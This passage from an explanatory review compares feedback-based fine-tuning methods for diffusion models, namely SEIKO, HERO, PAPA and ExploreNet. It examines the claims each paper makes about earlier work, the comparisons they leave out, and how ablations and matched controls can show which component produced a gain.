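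The description fits SEIKO's image experiment better than its method. In the experiment, the human rater was replaced by the LAION aesthetic predictor, which its developers had trained on more than 400,000 ratings. The method treats the predictor as an outside source of scores, so a person could provide them instead. A good/bad label, coded as 1 or 0, even fits SEIKO's theory, which assumes that each score is a true reward between 0 and 1 plus random noise.

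HERO still differs from SEIKO in its best-image reward, its reuse of liked starting noise and its use of DDPO, which does not need a differentiable reward. It also learned from only about 500 human labels per prompt, which may matter most in practice because nobody has shown that SEIKO works with so few. Hiranaka and colleagues could have tested this by giving SEIKO the same 512 labels per prompt, but they left it out of both their hand test and their four-prompt comparison. In the abstract, they present HERO's fourfold advantage over D3PO as one over "the best existing method" for correcting body parts, but without a test of SEIKO, the evidence supports only the comparison with D3PO.

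HERO may omit the comparison with SEIKO because ICLR, which published HERO in 2025, did not require authors to compare their work with papers published in the few months before its deadline. SEIKO appeared at another conference in July 2024, less than three months before that deadline. The timing excuses the missing experiment, but the description still needs correcting.

### PAPA's problem and SEIKO's

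Uehara and colleagues aim to fine-tune a pretrained diffusion model to generate images, proteins or molecules that score highly on an unknown reward, using as little feedback as possible. Sarkar and colleagues designed PAPA for nearly the same problem. They also start with a pretrained model, treat the task as reinforcement learning and collect feedback during training, but their unknown reward is one user's preference instead of, say, a molecule's bioactivity.

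That substitution changes the application more than the mathematics, because SEIKO can use any noisy score, including a person's. The technical difference is that SEIKO learns a reward model, while PAPA updates the generator directly from the feedback. Sarkar and colleagues justify the direct update by arguing that a reward model usually needs large-scale preference data. HERO is a partial counterexample, since each of its small reward networks was useful after a few hundred labels, although it had to handle only one prompt.

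Training without a reward model was not new either, as Yang and colleagues had already done it with D3PO. Personalisation was also not new. *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (2025) criticises Diffusion-DPO for learning one average taste for everybody, and presents a method that needs as few as four preference examples from a new user.

PAPA's remaining claims to novelty are its update for one user's live feedback, which is inspired by variational inference, and the faster EPAPA version. An experiment to show that this update is better than D3PO's would give both methods the same starting model and number of ratings. It would also need to include SEIKO or HERO to show that leaving out the reward model helps. Sarkar and colleagues have made such work easier by releasing code that saves every generated image used for fine-tuning at each step. Other researchers can count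 those images and see which digits or kinds of clothing the method generated.

### Which component caused the gain?

An ablation removes one component and leaves everything else unchanged. If the score stays the same, the component was unnecessary in that setting. If the score falls, the component contributed, but it may not have done so for the reason its designers give. Further controls test other explanations.

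| Control | What stays equal | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Everything but one component | The rest of the method produced the whole gain |
| Matched noise | Average variance of the noise | More noise of any kind would have done as well |
| Matched ratings | Number and kind of ratings | The method learned more because it received more feedback |
| Matched time | GPU hours | The method won through extra computation |

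Components can depend on each other, so removing them together is not enough. A complete test of SEIKO needs four versions: one with both the uncertainty bonus and the KL penalty, one with each alone, and one with neither. The bonus alone might score below the version with neither, because nothing would stop the generator from producing static, but the bonus could still help when combined with the penalty.

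ExploreNet has more of these controls than most methods. The matched-noise run suggests that the amount of noise does not explain the whole gain. Li and colleagues also tried other ways of turning the second network's output into noise scales, with one training run for each.

| Version | GenEval2 at update 3,060 |
|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 0.515 |
| Second network, standardised, with a learned overall scale and shift | 0.506 |
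| Second network, limited but not standardised | 0.536 |
| Second network, standardised and limited (the final ExploreNet) | 0.568 |

A second network was evidently not enough on its own, because one version did no better than Flow-GRPO. Both rejected versions could raise or lower the noise everywhere at once, so the results are consistent with ExploreNet gaining from distributing noise. But ExploreNet's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so single runs are not enough to rank the versions reliably. The researchers also chose the final version by its score on the same 80 test prompts that they used for the main GenEval2 result, which may have made that result slightly too favourable. This is less of a concern for the other benchmarks, which they did not use to choose the version.

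Another control would be to shuffle the scales that ExploreNet predicts among the elements of the latent. The average variance and the range of scales would stay the same, but the largest scales would no longer fall on the most influential channels. This would separate the effect of where the noise is placed from the effect of its unevenness. If the shuffled version performed as well as the original, the network would not have needed to learn where to put the noise.

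### Known parts in a new combination

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, told its reviewers in 2025 that originality does not require an entirely new method. A new combination of existing techniques counts if the paper explains the reasoning behind it. New insight into existing methods also counts.

SEIKO supports this view. Its bonus comes from bandit theory, and researchers had already fine-tuned diffusion models by backpropagation and with KL penalties. The regret theorem gives a reason for combining these parts, which is a theoretical contribution whether or not the bonus helped much in the image experiment.

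Li and colleagues are equally open about where ExploreNet came from. They write that it brings state-dependent exploration, which adapts random actions to the current situation, from other areas of reinforcement learning to diffusion models. They also cite earlier work that learned noise for other purposes. To apply the idea to a latent, they had to find out that its channels affect the picture unequally, and this finding would be useful even to someone who never trains an ExploreNet.

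On the other hand, combinations of known techniques are easy to try, so one can appear to help by chance. Ten techniques make 45 pairs. If none of the pairs helped and researchers tried each once on the same benchmark, the best would still appear to beat the average by about 2.2 standard deviations of the random error. Researchers can reduce this risk by stating in advance why a pair should help, and can check whether the gain is real with new training runs on prompts that were not used to choose the pair.

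Publication does not settle these questions. Conferences accepted SEIKO, HERO and PAPA, so reviewers judged each contribution to be sufficient, but they did not necessarily rerun the experiments, and HERO's description of SEIKO passed review.
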